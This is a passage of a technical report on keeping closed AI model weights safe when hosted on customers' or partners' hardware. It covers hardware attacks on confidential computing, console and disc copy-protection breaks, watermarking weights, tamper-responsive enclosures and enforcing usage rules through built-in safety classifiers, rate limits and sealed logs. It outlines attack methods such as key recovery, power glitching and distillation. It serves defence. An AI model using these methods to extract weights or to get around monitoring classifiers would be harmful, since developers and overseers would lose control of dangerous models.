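| Attacks EPYC Milan through software | Refusing keys to Milan | Seed of the signing keys (demonstrated) | Yes, if the verifier accepts Milan (inferred) |
| Taps the links between GPUs | Link encryption on Blackwell, none on Hopper | Intermediate results on Hopper (inferred) | No (inferred) |
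| Attaches an interposer to an Intel server's memory | Guards, tamper protection | Attestation-signing key (demonstrated) | Yes, if the verifier accepts that CPU (inferred) |
| Attaches an interposer to an AMD server's memory | Guards, tamper protection | Signing keys from a program in the CVM (demonstrated) | Unknown |
| Opens the GPU package | Dense packaging, risk of destroying the chip | Unknown | Unknown |

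## What consoles and copy protection show about hardware in the opponent's hands

Makers of game consoles and film discs have faced the same problem for decades. The machines they sell contain secrets, and buyers can open them at home and may gain from extracting those secrets. Chen, a Microsoft engineer, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that people had modified every console before the 2013 generation to play pirated games.

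### The original Xbox: a secret on an exposed connection

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, was supposed to run only software Microsoft had approved. It started from 512 bytes of code hidden inside one of its chips. This code contained the key to the next program, which was stored encrypted in an ordinary flash memory chip. Microsoft also put a decoy version of the startup code in the flash chip to mislead anyone who read that chip.

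The main processor was a separate chip, so the hidden code had to cross the circuit board every time the console started. It travelled unencrypted, and Microsoft relied on the connection's speed to keep people from reading it. Commercial equipment for reading such a connection cost more than $25,000. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes building a substitute in three weeks of spare time, for about $50 a board, and recovering the key.

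Every Xbox had the same key, so opening one console was enough to get the key for all of them. Anyone who knew the key could write startup software that any Xbox would accept, because the hidden code only checked for an expected number near the end of the decrypted program. Huang recommended digital signatures instead. The console would then need only a public key to check a program, and Microsoft would keep the private key that signs it.

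This remedy helps less with closed weights. A console maker mainly wants to control which programs run, and a signature check can do that without any secret in the machine. A developer wants to stop the host from reading the weights, which must be readable somewhere in the machine while the model runs.

Huang's other option was to encrypt the connection, which would add delay, use more power and reduce reliability. NVIDIA has accepted some of these drawbacks in its confidential GPUs.

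### The PlayStation 3: an error that gave away a master key

Sony lost control of its private signing key even though it had kept the key out of the PlayStation 3. On 29 December 2010 a group called fail0verflow claimed at a hacker conference that it could recover the key, as Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010) reported. Grieu and Desperrier (2011) explained in an online discussion that the key was recoverable because Sony's software had used the same secret random number in several signatures.

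Sony's signature scheme needs a new random number for each signature. A single signature gives one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number, which isn't enough to find either. Two signatures made with the same random number give two equations with the same unknowns, so anyone can solve for both.

Within days, another hacker published the console's root key, which anyone could use to make a program look like Sony's own (SiliconANGLE, *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3*, 2011). Sony had already sold more than 35 million of the consoles, according to *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010). Replacing the key would have been difficult because those consoles and their owners' existing games depended on it.

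A developer of closed models has similar master keys, which it uses to sign leases and guest images. A bug in its signing software could expose them, no matter how secure the host's hardware is.

Errors in implementation and security architecture are common. *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), traces well-known incidents to them. Its examples include modchips, which people add to consoles to bypass the maker's checks.

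### The Xbox One: designed against its owner

For the Xbox One, released in 2013, Microsoft assumed the attacker would be the console's owner. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises the threat model from another of Chen's talks. The designers trusted only the processor chip, whose features were too small to alter economically. They assumed the owner could attach equipment to every pin, so they treated everything arriving from flash memory, disks and even main memory as possibly false.

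Microsoft also wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. This target makes sense if a successful attacker saves only the price of some games. TEE.fail, the 2025 attack on server memory, needs equipment that costs up to $1,000, so by this standard it might have been expensive enough to ignore, but it could give the attacker a leading model. Microsoft's threat model for a console was stricter in one respect than Intel's and AMD's are for servers, because it covered an owner who tampers with the memory.

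The Xbox One made each key available only at the startup stage that needed it. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys also changed between software versions, so breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt later ones. The exception was the first startup code, which Microsoft had built permanently into the chip and couldn't update.

In 2019 Chen said that no one had enabled piracy or cheating on the Xbox One in almost six years. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the console's permanent startup code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls it the first successful attack at this level in about 12 years. The attack disturbs the power supply at precisely timed moments. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and finding the right timing took millions of test runs. A successful attempt gives complete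 control of early versions of the console, and Microsoft can't patch the flaw. TechSpot expects limited practical harm to Microsoft because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One.

The games themselves leaked earlier. In *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a forum discussion, one participant notes that people had already extracted decrypted games. Another, who helped with an earlier exploit, replies that it never took over the console's main operating system, but that its creators were surprised to find they could access decrypted games. This is a warning for developers of closed models, because the weights are more like the games than the startup code. The 12-year record is impressive but overstates how long the console kept its contents secret.

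### Film discs: revoking keys after a leak

Blu-ray discs use a system called AACS, in which each licensed player has its own keys. A disc carries data that approved players can use to calculate the film's key. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body, AACS LA, can revoke them by excluding them from new discs.

*Full AACSess*, a talk at CCC's hacker congress, reports that AACS LA revoked leaked keys quickly. But people kept extracting new ones from software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware. Revocation protected later films until the next leak, but not discs already in people's homes.

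AACS LA therefore required stronger hardware for Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K version. On a PC, the only licensed player was CyberLink's PowerDVD, which needed an Intel processor with SGX. PowerDVD received the keys after contacting CyberLink's server and passing attestation, much as a CVM receives the key to a model.

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, the study also known as SGX.Fail, defeated this arrangement without opening a computer. They used a known flaw to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Intel processor, then signed a false report with it. CyberLink's server sent the disc keys to a program running outside SGX. With those keys, the researchers played a 4K disc on a Linux computer that had no SGX support.

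CyberLink could have prevented this by rejecting the processor, which the attestation service had marked as out of date. But CyberLink accepted such processors. Bringing one up to date meant updating the motherboard's firmware, which few people will do to watch a film, and the updates came slowly. Van Schaik and colleagues checked how six motherboard makers responded to six serious flaws. A maker typically took about 52 days to release an update for half of its products.

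A developer with 20 professional hosts can insist on updates more easily than CyberLink could, though it may face the same pressure to make exceptions.

Playing Ultra HD discs on a PC also depended on SGX, a feature of Intel's processors. Intel dropped SGX from its 11th-generation Core processors, so the discs don't play on PCs with those or newer Core chips. A developer whose sites all depend on one chip feature should plan for the chipmaker dropping it.

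### Which lessons apply to closed weights

Chen's rule about keys seems worth copying. Once the CVM has decrypted the weights and loaded them into the GPU, it can erase the model key from its memory. An attacker who breaks into the CVM a week later would then have to get the weights themselves, which are much larger than a 32-byte key.

Developers should also inspect a guest image before signing it and remove whatever they used for testing. CyberLink shipped PowerDVD with a module apparently meant for internal debugging, which contained, without protection, the AACS code that the licensing body required companies to hide. Huang found that the Xbox's circuit board had test points for every pin of the flash chip. They helped the factory find faults, but an attacker could also have used them to install new software without soldering.

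Separate keys for each site prevent an attacker from using one site's key to unlock another's file. Secret Network, the blockchain that Chuang and colleagues attacked in 2025, had relied on one shared secret. In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues extracted that secret from a machine they had bought, and it unlocked the network's entire history of private transactions. Changing the secret can protect future transactions, but it can't make the old ones private again.

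SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* advises software makers to plan for recovery before the next flaw appears. Secret Network stopped admitting new machines eight weeks after a processor flaw became public. During that time, anyone could have joined with a vulnerable machine, stored the network's encrypted secret and decrypted it later. A host could likewise save the encrypted weights and an encrypted copy of their key, then wait for a suitable attack. The developer therefore needs to be able to reject a whole processor type within hours.

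Even a fast recovery achieves less for weights than for films. If AACS LA revokes a leaked key, the thief keeps the old films but cannot use that key to decrypt next month's releases. Someone who steals a model already has everything they wanted, so new keys would protect only the developer's next model.

In other ways the developer is better off than a console maker. Microsoft sold millions of consoles and couldn't inspect them, whereas a developer may have a few dozen servers, each covered by a contract. Suppose that an attack on a server succeeded as rarely as Gaasedelen's, and that each restart took five minutes. The host would need an average of

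10,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 35 days

of continual restarts. At a connected site, a server that stops answering for a month would attract attention.

But the host can buy identical chips and practise on those first. It may also have far more money and staff than console hobbyists, particularly if a government supports it. The chips also attract other attackers. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* argues that Microsoft relied on one security system to stop several groups with different aims, which increased the number of people working to break it. Intel's protections have the same problem because people study them to copy films or read blockchain transactions, and some of the attacks they find also work against a model server.

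If protection lasted 12 years, a leading model would probably lose most of its commercial value before the protection failed, but it might still be useful to someone making a weapon.

### One secret at 200 sites

A console maker can survive many individual break-ins, but a developer can lose its model through one. Suppose that 200 independent sites each have a 0.5 percent chance of losing the weights in a year. By the formula used earlier for ten sites, the chance of at least one loss is

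1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 63%

Over five years it rises to more than 99 percent. The 0.5 percent rate is an illustration, because nobody has published a loss rate for hosted weights. The table shows the result for other invented rates.

| Yearly chance per site | 10 sites | 50 sites | 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.3% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% |

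If each site has a 0.5 percent chance of a loss per year, the developer could use at most 21 sites if it wanted to keep the yearly chance of at least one loss below 10 percent. To use all 200 sites and keep that chance below 5 percent, it would need a rate of about 0.026 percent per site, or one loss in roughly 3,900 site-years. No developer could show such a low rate from experience, because 200 sites would take almost 20 years to accumulate 3,900 site-years.

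Real sites also share weaknesses. Suppose there is an additional 5 percent chance each year that someone finds a flaw that works everywhere and uses it before the developer can respond. With 200 sites, the total chance rises only from 63 to 65 percent, but with 10 sites it almost doubles, from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. Reducing the number of sites therefore helps a great deal at first, but a developer with only a handful gains more by preparing for a shared flaw.

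These figures make a strong case against sending the most dangerous models to hundreds of customers.

### Marking each host's copy

A developer that can't prevent every theft may still be able to find out which host the model was stolen from. The film industry calls this traitor tracing. For example, a studio could make two almost identical versions of each of eight short scenes and give each group of players keys for a different one of the 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, combinations. The combination in a pirated copy identifies the group whose keys decrypted it. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different keys and use the tracing system in AACS 2.1. When a pirated film appears, CyberLink could revoke the keys of the group it came from without affecting other customers.

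A developer could similarly give each host slightly different weights. Marks in the last digits of the parameters would be easy to add, but a thief might erase them unintentionally by rounding the numbers to save memory. A more durable method adds a faint random pattern across a large part of the model. The developer can then subtract the original weights from a stolen copy and compare what remains with each host's pattern.

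Suppose the developer raises or lowers each of *N* parameters by an amount *d*, and the thief then adds independent random noise of typical size *s* to hide the pattern. The strength of the match, in standard deviations, is roughly

*z* = (*d* / *s*) × √*N*

With a billion marked parameters, a pattern a thousand times weaker than the noise would give a *z* of about 32, a match far too strong to be chance. If two hosts averaged their copies to weaken the marks, each pattern would drop to half its strength, and *z* would fall to about 16 under the same noise. With ten hosts, *z* would be about 3, which is weak evidence when there are 200 suspects.

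This calculation is optimistic, because a thief can do more than add noise. Further training changes the weights in ways that aren't random. A thief could also rearrange the model's internal units without changing its answers, although the developer might reverse this by comparing the copy with the original. The most thorough method is to train a new model on the stolen one's answers, which removes the pattern because the new model has its own weights. But this training is expensive, and the new model may be worse. Marks in weights probably survive careless copying, but developers shouldn't count on them against a skilled thief.

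The developer also has to obtain the stolen file to check it for a pattern. If the thief only sells answers, the developer would need a mark in the model's behaviour, such as an unusual reply to a secret question, with a different question for each host. Further training might remove this mark too, and customers may object to hidden behaviour in a model they pay for.

Tracing deters a host only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a stolen copy has a 10 percent chance of reaching the developer, and the mark has a 50 percent chance of surviving. The host then has a 5 percent chance of being identified, so its losses if caught would have to be more than 20 times what it gains. A large hosting firm might have that much to lose, but a small one might not.

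A mark also shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. An honest host whose employee sold the weights would look the same as a host that stole them. The host could also claim that the leak came from the developer, which made the marked copy and may have kept one. The developer could reduce this problem by giving the host the only marked copy and storing just the pattern, but it could still recreate the file. In a dispute, the logs of who received which copy would therefore matter as much as the mark.

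Tracing is least useful against an intelligence agency that uses the model in secret. The agency doesn't have to publish the weights or sell access to them, so the developer may never get a copy to examine.

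## Adding physical safeguards around the machine

Marking each host's copy of the weights helps only after someone steals one. Physical safeguards act earlier, when the host opens the server or attaches something to it. Some leave traces for an inspector to find (tamper evidence), and others make the machine destroy its secrets immediately (tamper response). The memory-bus attacks of 2025 need only a short time with the case open, so traces found a month later may help punish the thief but come too late to prevent the theft.

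### Checking what arrives

The cheapest safeguard is a record of every part, made before the host receives the server. Someone at the factory notes the serial numbers, photographs the boards and reads the processors' identities, and someone at the site compares the delivered machine with the record. This check would probably catch an interposer, which sits visibly between a memory module and its slot.

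NVIDIA's deployment checklist covers the model and number of servers and GPUs, the memory, the drives and the firmware versions, but not serial numbers. The developer should add them, because otherwise a host could swap in another processor of the same model.

Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute. It says it photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server, activates a tamper switch, and checks the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) notes that third parties can't verify this process independently.

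An attacker can tamper with the server during delivery. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, planted devices inside and sent the boxes on. The record also shows only the server's state on arrival, so the developer needs a new check after every repair.

### Seals, cameras and visits

A seal shows whether someone has opened the case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material, has long used metal seals with a unique pattern inside. It photographs the pattern before use and compares the photograph with the seal when it comes back. But Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos tested more than 200 kinds of seals and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat them.

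Cameras can catch someone replacing a seal, as long as the host leaves them running. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency had no way to put them back. A developer is in a better position because it can stop renewing the model's lease when the video stops.

A large cloud can also build detection into the server. Google's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes custom motherboards that have no debugging ports and that signal when someone plugs a device into a bus connector or removes one. Google treats repair staff as possible attackers because they have a legitimate reason to handle the machines. Google wrote this in September 2024, before the interposer studies, and it's unclear whether the signals would detect a board placed under a memory module. These motherboards are in Google's own data centres, whereas a customer running Gemini on its own premises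 uses a Dell server.

Google's data centres also have metal detectors that can spot someone carrying out a terabyte of weights on a drive, but they wouldn't help against a thief who had copied a 32-byte signing key onto a slip of paper.

Inspection visits rarely catch an attack in progress. Suppose a host leaves an interposer in place for one day, and the developer makes *k* unannounced visits a year. The chance that at least one visit falls on that day is

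1 − (1 − 1/365)<sup>*k*</sup>

or about 3 percent for monthly visits and 13 percent for weekly ones. If the server has a seal that reveals half of all openings, a single later visit has a 50 percent chance of exposing the attack. Visits are therefore useful mainly because somebody looks at the seals.

### Somebody else in the building

The developer can station its own staff beside the machine, as Google does in effect when it operates Gemini at air-gapped sites. A guard who answers to the developer can refuse to let anyone open the case. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $150,000 each, they cost $750,000 a year, probably more than the server.

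A neutral operator can spread this cost over many customers. From 2016, T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee for Microsoft's German cloud and controlled Microsoft's access to customers' data. This kept a powerful company away from data on machines it had supplied, much as a developer wants to keep a host away from model weights on the host's machines. But Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, saying that the cloud's isolation limited what it could offer.

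For closed weights, the simplest physical safeguard is to put the customer's server in a third party's data centre, where the customer can use it but can't touch it without an escort. Many customers could accept this, though not those that need the model to work when their own building is cut off from outside networks. The escort can be bribed, so two people from different employers should attend every repair.

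### Enclosures that erase their keys

Hardware security modules show what tamper response means in practice. The current US standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels.

| Level | Physical requirement | Equivalent for a model server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | A standard server |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings | A sealed case that someone inspects |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door | A case with switches wired to a key eraser |
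| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | A sensor mesh around the whole machine |

The card industry similarly requires payment terminals to detect an intrusion, erase their secret keys and stop working. A small battery keeps the sensors running when the terminal is unplugged.

Both kinds of device have failed outside the protected area. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, of Cambridge University, used a bent paper clip to tap the connection between the customer's card and a certified terminal. The terminal's keys stayed safe, but the card's data crossed a wire that the sensors didn't cover. Server processors have much the same problem, because the chip is well protected but its path to memory is exposed.

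Software flaws can also defeat the best enclosure. IBM's 4758 module met the highest level of an earlier version of the standard, yet in 2001 Bond and Clayton, also at Cambridge, showed that a bank insider could extract its keys by sending it legitimate commands in an unexpected order. A bug in an inference server could similarly expose the weights without any physical tampering for the enclosure to detect.

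A tamper switch on a model server also has to erase any secrets an attacker could use after the server shuts down. The weights in GPU memory disappear soon after the power is cut, and the encrypted copy on disk is useless without its key. But the CPU's attestation key depends partly on secrets fixed permanently in the chip, which a switch can't erase. An attacker could trigger the alarm, lose the running model, and then take as long as needed to extract the attestation key.

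The developer could solve this by storing a separate secret in battery-backed memory that the enclosure erases when someone opens it. The key broker would release the model key only to a machine that passed attestation and proved it still had this secret, so a stolen Intel key would no longer be enough. Someone who got past the enclosure's sensors could still take both the Intel key and the secret.

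### Why a GPU server is harder to enclose

A security module is a small card that uses little power, so its maker can wrap it completely. The server for Gemini's connected version can draw 11 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If air warms by 15 °C as it passes through the case, removing that heat takes

11 kW / (1.2 kJ per m³ per °C × 15 °C) ≈ 0.6 m³ of air per second

Air vents that large also let in probes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies this as a basic difficulty, since the enclosure must shed heat without weakening the security boundary. With water cooling, about a quarter of a litre per second carries the same heat if the water warms by 10 °C, and two hoses are much easier to guard than a grille.

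Repairs are the other difficulty. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have about 0.7 such faults a year, and a fleet of 20 would have about 15. Serving a model may strain the hardware less than training does, and a restart fixes some faults. But each time a technician opens the case, the enclosure erases its secret, and someone the developer trusts has to inspect the machine and install a new secret.

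*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers enclosures ranging in size from a single chip or accelerator board to a whole rack. Smaller enclosures are easier to seal and replace, but they leave more wires outside. A rack-sized enclosure covers those wires, but then even a failed fan has to be treated as a security event. The paper also suggests building in a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure's material. Drilling through the enclosure changes these irregularities and so destroys the key, without needing a battery or a mechanism to erase it.

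For large enclosures, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests an anti-tamper radio, which sends radio waves through the interior and measures their reflections. A breach would change the reflections, and the machine could then delete its weights and keys. Spinning fans and moving cables would also change them, so the sensor would have to detect a thin probe without letting these normal changes trigger a deletion.

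### Refusing reports from unknown places

A developer can get some of the benefit of a guarded building without visiting it by accepting attestation only from machines known to be inside. Since the 2025 attacks, several groups have proposed ways to do this, often called "proof of cloud".

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) supplements the CPU's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a machine loaded at startup. The data-centre operator certifies the TPM as its own. The verifier requests both reports together from the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and compares the startup measurements that appear in both. If a host ran the CVM on its own premises and forwarded the TPM requests to a genuine cloud machine, the two sets of measurements should disagree.

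On a bare-metal server, where the tenant installs the host software, the design also links the CVM to the TPM. The TPM releases its signing key only if approved host software has started, and the CVM puts a fingerprint of that key into its own report. The prototype ran on Intel machines in Google Cloud. AMD's processors don't yet record enough about later stages of startup for the method to work.

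These checks assume that the operator won't physically attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and business from an attack than it could gain. That is plausible when the target is a blockchain service renting a few servers, but less convincing when it is the weights of a leading model, and it doesn't apply when the operator is a customer with no hosting business to lose. The checks also assume that nobody can forge the CPU's signature, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key might pair a forged report with a genuine TPM report from a rented machine.

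Looking up the processor's identity, which is in a certificate that Intel signs, deals better with stolen keys. A developer's own list of approved CPUs helps in much the same way. Google now keeps a public registry of its confidential hosts, so one web request shows whether a report came from a Google machine. The registry covers only Google's hosts. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the lookup to its verification library. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* adds a check on which virtual machine produced the report.

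Intel has proposed a version that any host could adopt. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks that the statement and the attestation report identify the same machine. Either the owner or a service acting for the owner can sign the statement, so the developer has to decide whose signatures to accept.

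The statement proves who owns the machine but not where it is. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a corrupt operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building and keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its inventory. The draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a machine left at a random time, its endorsement would stay valid for another two and a half years on average. With 30-day endorsements, the average falls to 15 days. A factory reset also gives the machine a new identity, but a thief has no reason to do one.

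iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes an alliance that puts the operator under some outside scrutiny. Several independent members have to approve a machine before its identity and location enter a public registry. iExec sells confidential computing services, and the approval still describes the machine only when the members vetted it. By contrast, a developer using Microsoft's Azure has to trust Microsoft's signature, which the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls "a proprietary black box".

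Timing gives a rough check on the machine's location that doesn't depend on the operator. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers a challenge from a nearby server within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres from that server. This can reveal that the machine has been moved abroad, but not that it has been moved to the next room.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

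CloakLM needs no new hardware and adds about 300 lines of code to common serving software. It scatters the model's memory pages across GPU memory, loads the layers in random order, and fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic.

Jain and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB of GPU memory from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. It also added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time. At that rate, a 600 GB model would take an extra 11 minutes to load, though eight GPUs loading over separate links might need less. The operator can reshuffle the pages every 1,000 to 1,500 steps with little effect on speed.

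They also tested loading the layers in random order as a defence against someone tapping the PCIe link. They simulated the tap in software by recording the transfers and replaying them as an attacker would see them. The random order reduced the accuracy of a rebuilt two-category classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing.

CloakLM's main problem for closed weights is its threat model, which trusts the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine serving the model. On most customers' premises, the host controls at least the hypervisor. Running CloakLM inside a CVM should help, because it would put the map of the scattered pages in protected memory. Jain and colleagues say that the two approaches complement each other, but they didn't test the combination because their GPUs had no confidential mode.

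CloakLM's stated aim is to make reconstructing the weights more expensive than training an equivalent model. An eight-hour test can't show that it does, because a host may have months to try. CloakLM is probably worth adding because it has so little overhead, but a developer shouldn't treat it as a reason to ship weights to a riskier site.

### What new chips would change

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts "every bus" across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink connections. This should defeat simple taps on the links inside the rack. Interposers may still work, because they worked against Intel's memory bus, which was also encrypted. The developer should ask NVIDIA whether Rubin's memory encryption is deterministic, as Intel's was. NVIDIA makes Rubin's CPU itself, so the attacks on Intel and AMD don't apply directly, but nobody has shown that it resists similar ones.

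Jain and colleagues add that the protection ends at the rack. A model spread over several racks sends data between them across an ordinary network, and the developer has to encrypt that traffic separately. One machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for the whole group.

Encrypting the contents of GPU memory would close a larger gap, at a high price in chip area. *SeDA* (2025), a study of secure accelerators that used simulations, explains that a standard encryption engine handles 16 bytes at a time, so designers add more engines to keep up with the memory. VentureBeat gives Rubin's memory speed as about 22 terabytes a second per GPU. With engines that each process 1.5 billion blocks a second, an assumed but realistic rate, one GPU would need

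22 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (16 × 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 917 engines

Blackwell, at about 8 terabytes a second, would need around 333. The problem therefore gets harder as memory gets faster.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a more radical design called a secure weight module. The device would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software, and would accept only a few kinds of request. This design would protect against a buggy inference server as well as an interposer, but it would be hard to adapt to new kinds of model, and it remains a proposal.

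The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of RAND's five protection levels, requires accelerators that protect the weights even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt it. The standard also calls for rooms built to US rules for classified material, shielded racks, and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. A national laboratory may already have such rooms, but an ordinary company probably can't justify building one to run a chatbot.

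### What to require from each kind of host

| Host | Require | How to see that it is working | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cloud | Identity lookup for every machine; two people at each repair; alerts from server connectors | The developer's verifier logs only listed machines, and repair records match restarts | A report from an unlisted machine, or a restart with no repair record |
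| Specialist host | The developer's own parts list; photographed seals; endorsements lasting 30 days or less; escorted repairs | Surprise visits find the right seals and serial numbers | A gap in the video, or a replaced part nobody reported |
| Government network | Shielded room; joint opening of the case by laboratory and developer staff; agreed access for inspectors | Both sides sign each opening, and inspectors get in on the agreed date | Delayed visits, or new staff whom the developer can't identify |
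| Customer's premises | A neutral data centre if possible; otherwise an enclosure that erases a second secret, with short leases | The enclosure answers a fresh challenge before each lease renewal | Repeated "false alarms", or a server that goes silent and returns after a long repair |

A customer that refuses both an enclosure and a neutral building should get a weaker model.

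## Enforcing usage rules on systems the developer cannot see into

An enclosure can keep the weights inside the server, but it doesn't restrict how the customer uses the model. Developers of closed models set an acceptable-use policy that lists what customers may not do. On its own service, a developer enforces this policy largely by reviewing prompts and answers. Classifiers, smaller programs that score each exchange for signs of misuse, handle most of this review, and people check some of the cases they flag.

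Many customers run the model on site so that the developer can't read their prompts. In NVIDIA's design for closed models, the developer can't see the inputs or outputs, and the customer decides what the system may log or keep. This protects the privacy of a hospital's patients, for example, but it also prevents the developer from checking conversations for violations of its usage rules.

### What the developer can no longer do

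On its own service, a developer can ban one person who asks for help with a weapon without affecting other users. At a customer's site, the customer manages the user accounts, so the developer can only cut off the whole site, which is a harsh response to one employee's misconduct.

The developer also loses the ability to compare requests across customers. If dozens of new accounts ask about the same unusual chemical in one week, a developer running a central service can notice the pattern. When those requests go to separate sites, no one sees more than one or two of them.

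Distillation, in which a rival copies a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers, is also harder to detect on a customer's hardware. It requires a great many answers, and on a developer's service, requesting them produces unusual traffic and a large bill. If an on-site customer pays a flat fee, as with Gemini on Dell servers, heavy use does not increase the bill, so the developer cannot detect it from billing records.

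Finally, new filters take longer to reach a customer's site. A developer can change a filter on its own service within a day, but the site has to wait for a newly approved guest image. Google Cloud gives customers of its air-gapped platform 30 days to install new releases of the software they run themselves, though this deadline doesn't apply to Gemini, which Google operates. Changing the model's own behaviour takes even longer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department then test before anyone uses it.

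### Google's terms on misuse and safety filters

Google Cloud's terms for the air-gapped platform incorporate Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, including any later changes. Google can therefore change the rules at every site by editing a web page, but this does not update the filters at those sites. The terms also prohibit customers from using the generative services for clinical purposes, offering them on websites aimed at people under 18, or using the answers to create models similar to Google's.

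Google can suspend a customer on suspicion of copying answers or serving children. The clause granting this power doesn't mention the prohibited-use policy or the clinical ban, although Google's main agreement with the customer may cover them.

Where a service permits it, the terms let customers disable or modify the safety filters, or instruct Google to do so. The customer is then "solely responsible" for the output, but nothing in the clause prevents harmful output or requires the customer to explain why it wants the filters off. Google's own operators run the machines that serve Gemini, so Google can probably find out which filters are off. The terms don't specify whether those operators may look at prompts.

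### Controls that can work inside the customer's building

A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are built into the weights, so they work without a network connection and without anyone reading the prompts. But the model can use only what is in the conversation, so it can't check whether someone asking about a virus works on vaccines. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make a model usable for the CDC's work.

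**Classifiers in the guest image.** Since the developer controls the guest image and the key-release policy in NVIDIA's design, it could build a classifier into the image and have the key store release keys only to images that contain it. This seems a natural extension of the design, though NVIDIA doesn't mention safety classifiers. The classifier can block a request inside the protected machine without revealing it to anyone. Attestation must cover the classifier's settings as well as its code, because an approved classifier blocks nothing if its threshold is set too high.

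The customer will want proof that the classifier doesn't leak prompts. NVIDIA suggests that the two sides agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules instead of showing each other all their code. It adds that code that handles customers' data may still need a source review or an outside audit.

**Rate limits.** A limit on the number of answers per day slows down copying. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its small 2025 models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its larger R1 model. Suppose a customer normally needs 100,000 answers a day and the developer sets the limit at 120,000. An employee who used only the spare capacity would need

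800,000 / 20,000 = 40 days

to collect as many. But if the customer itself wanted to copy the model and used the whole server for this, it would need less than a week. A lower limit would hardly change the second figure, and it would interrupt ordinary work on busy days.

A classifier in the image could also check for copying directly, for instance by flagging long series of exam-style questions unrelated to the customer's business. It would sometimes flag legitimate use, since a company testing the model before buying more servers might send the same kind of questions. Google's terms ban copying but describe no method of detecting it at an air-gapped site.

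**Sealed logs.** The system can record every prompt and answer in encrypted form, so that neither side can read the log alone. One way is to split the key *k* into two shares. The customer gets a random number *a* of the same length, and the developer gets

*b* = *k* ⊕ *a*

where ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Either share alone looks random and reveals nothing, but combining them in the same way gives back *k*. With a slightly more complicated scheme, any two of three shares open the log, and an arbitrator could hold the third in case one side refuses. The protected machine has to erase *k* after sealing the log, or someone who later broke into it could read everything.

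Customers may reasonably dislike keeping logs, because a log that someone can open is riskier than no log. They also control the disk and how long the logs are kept, so the developer has to get a retention period into the contract.

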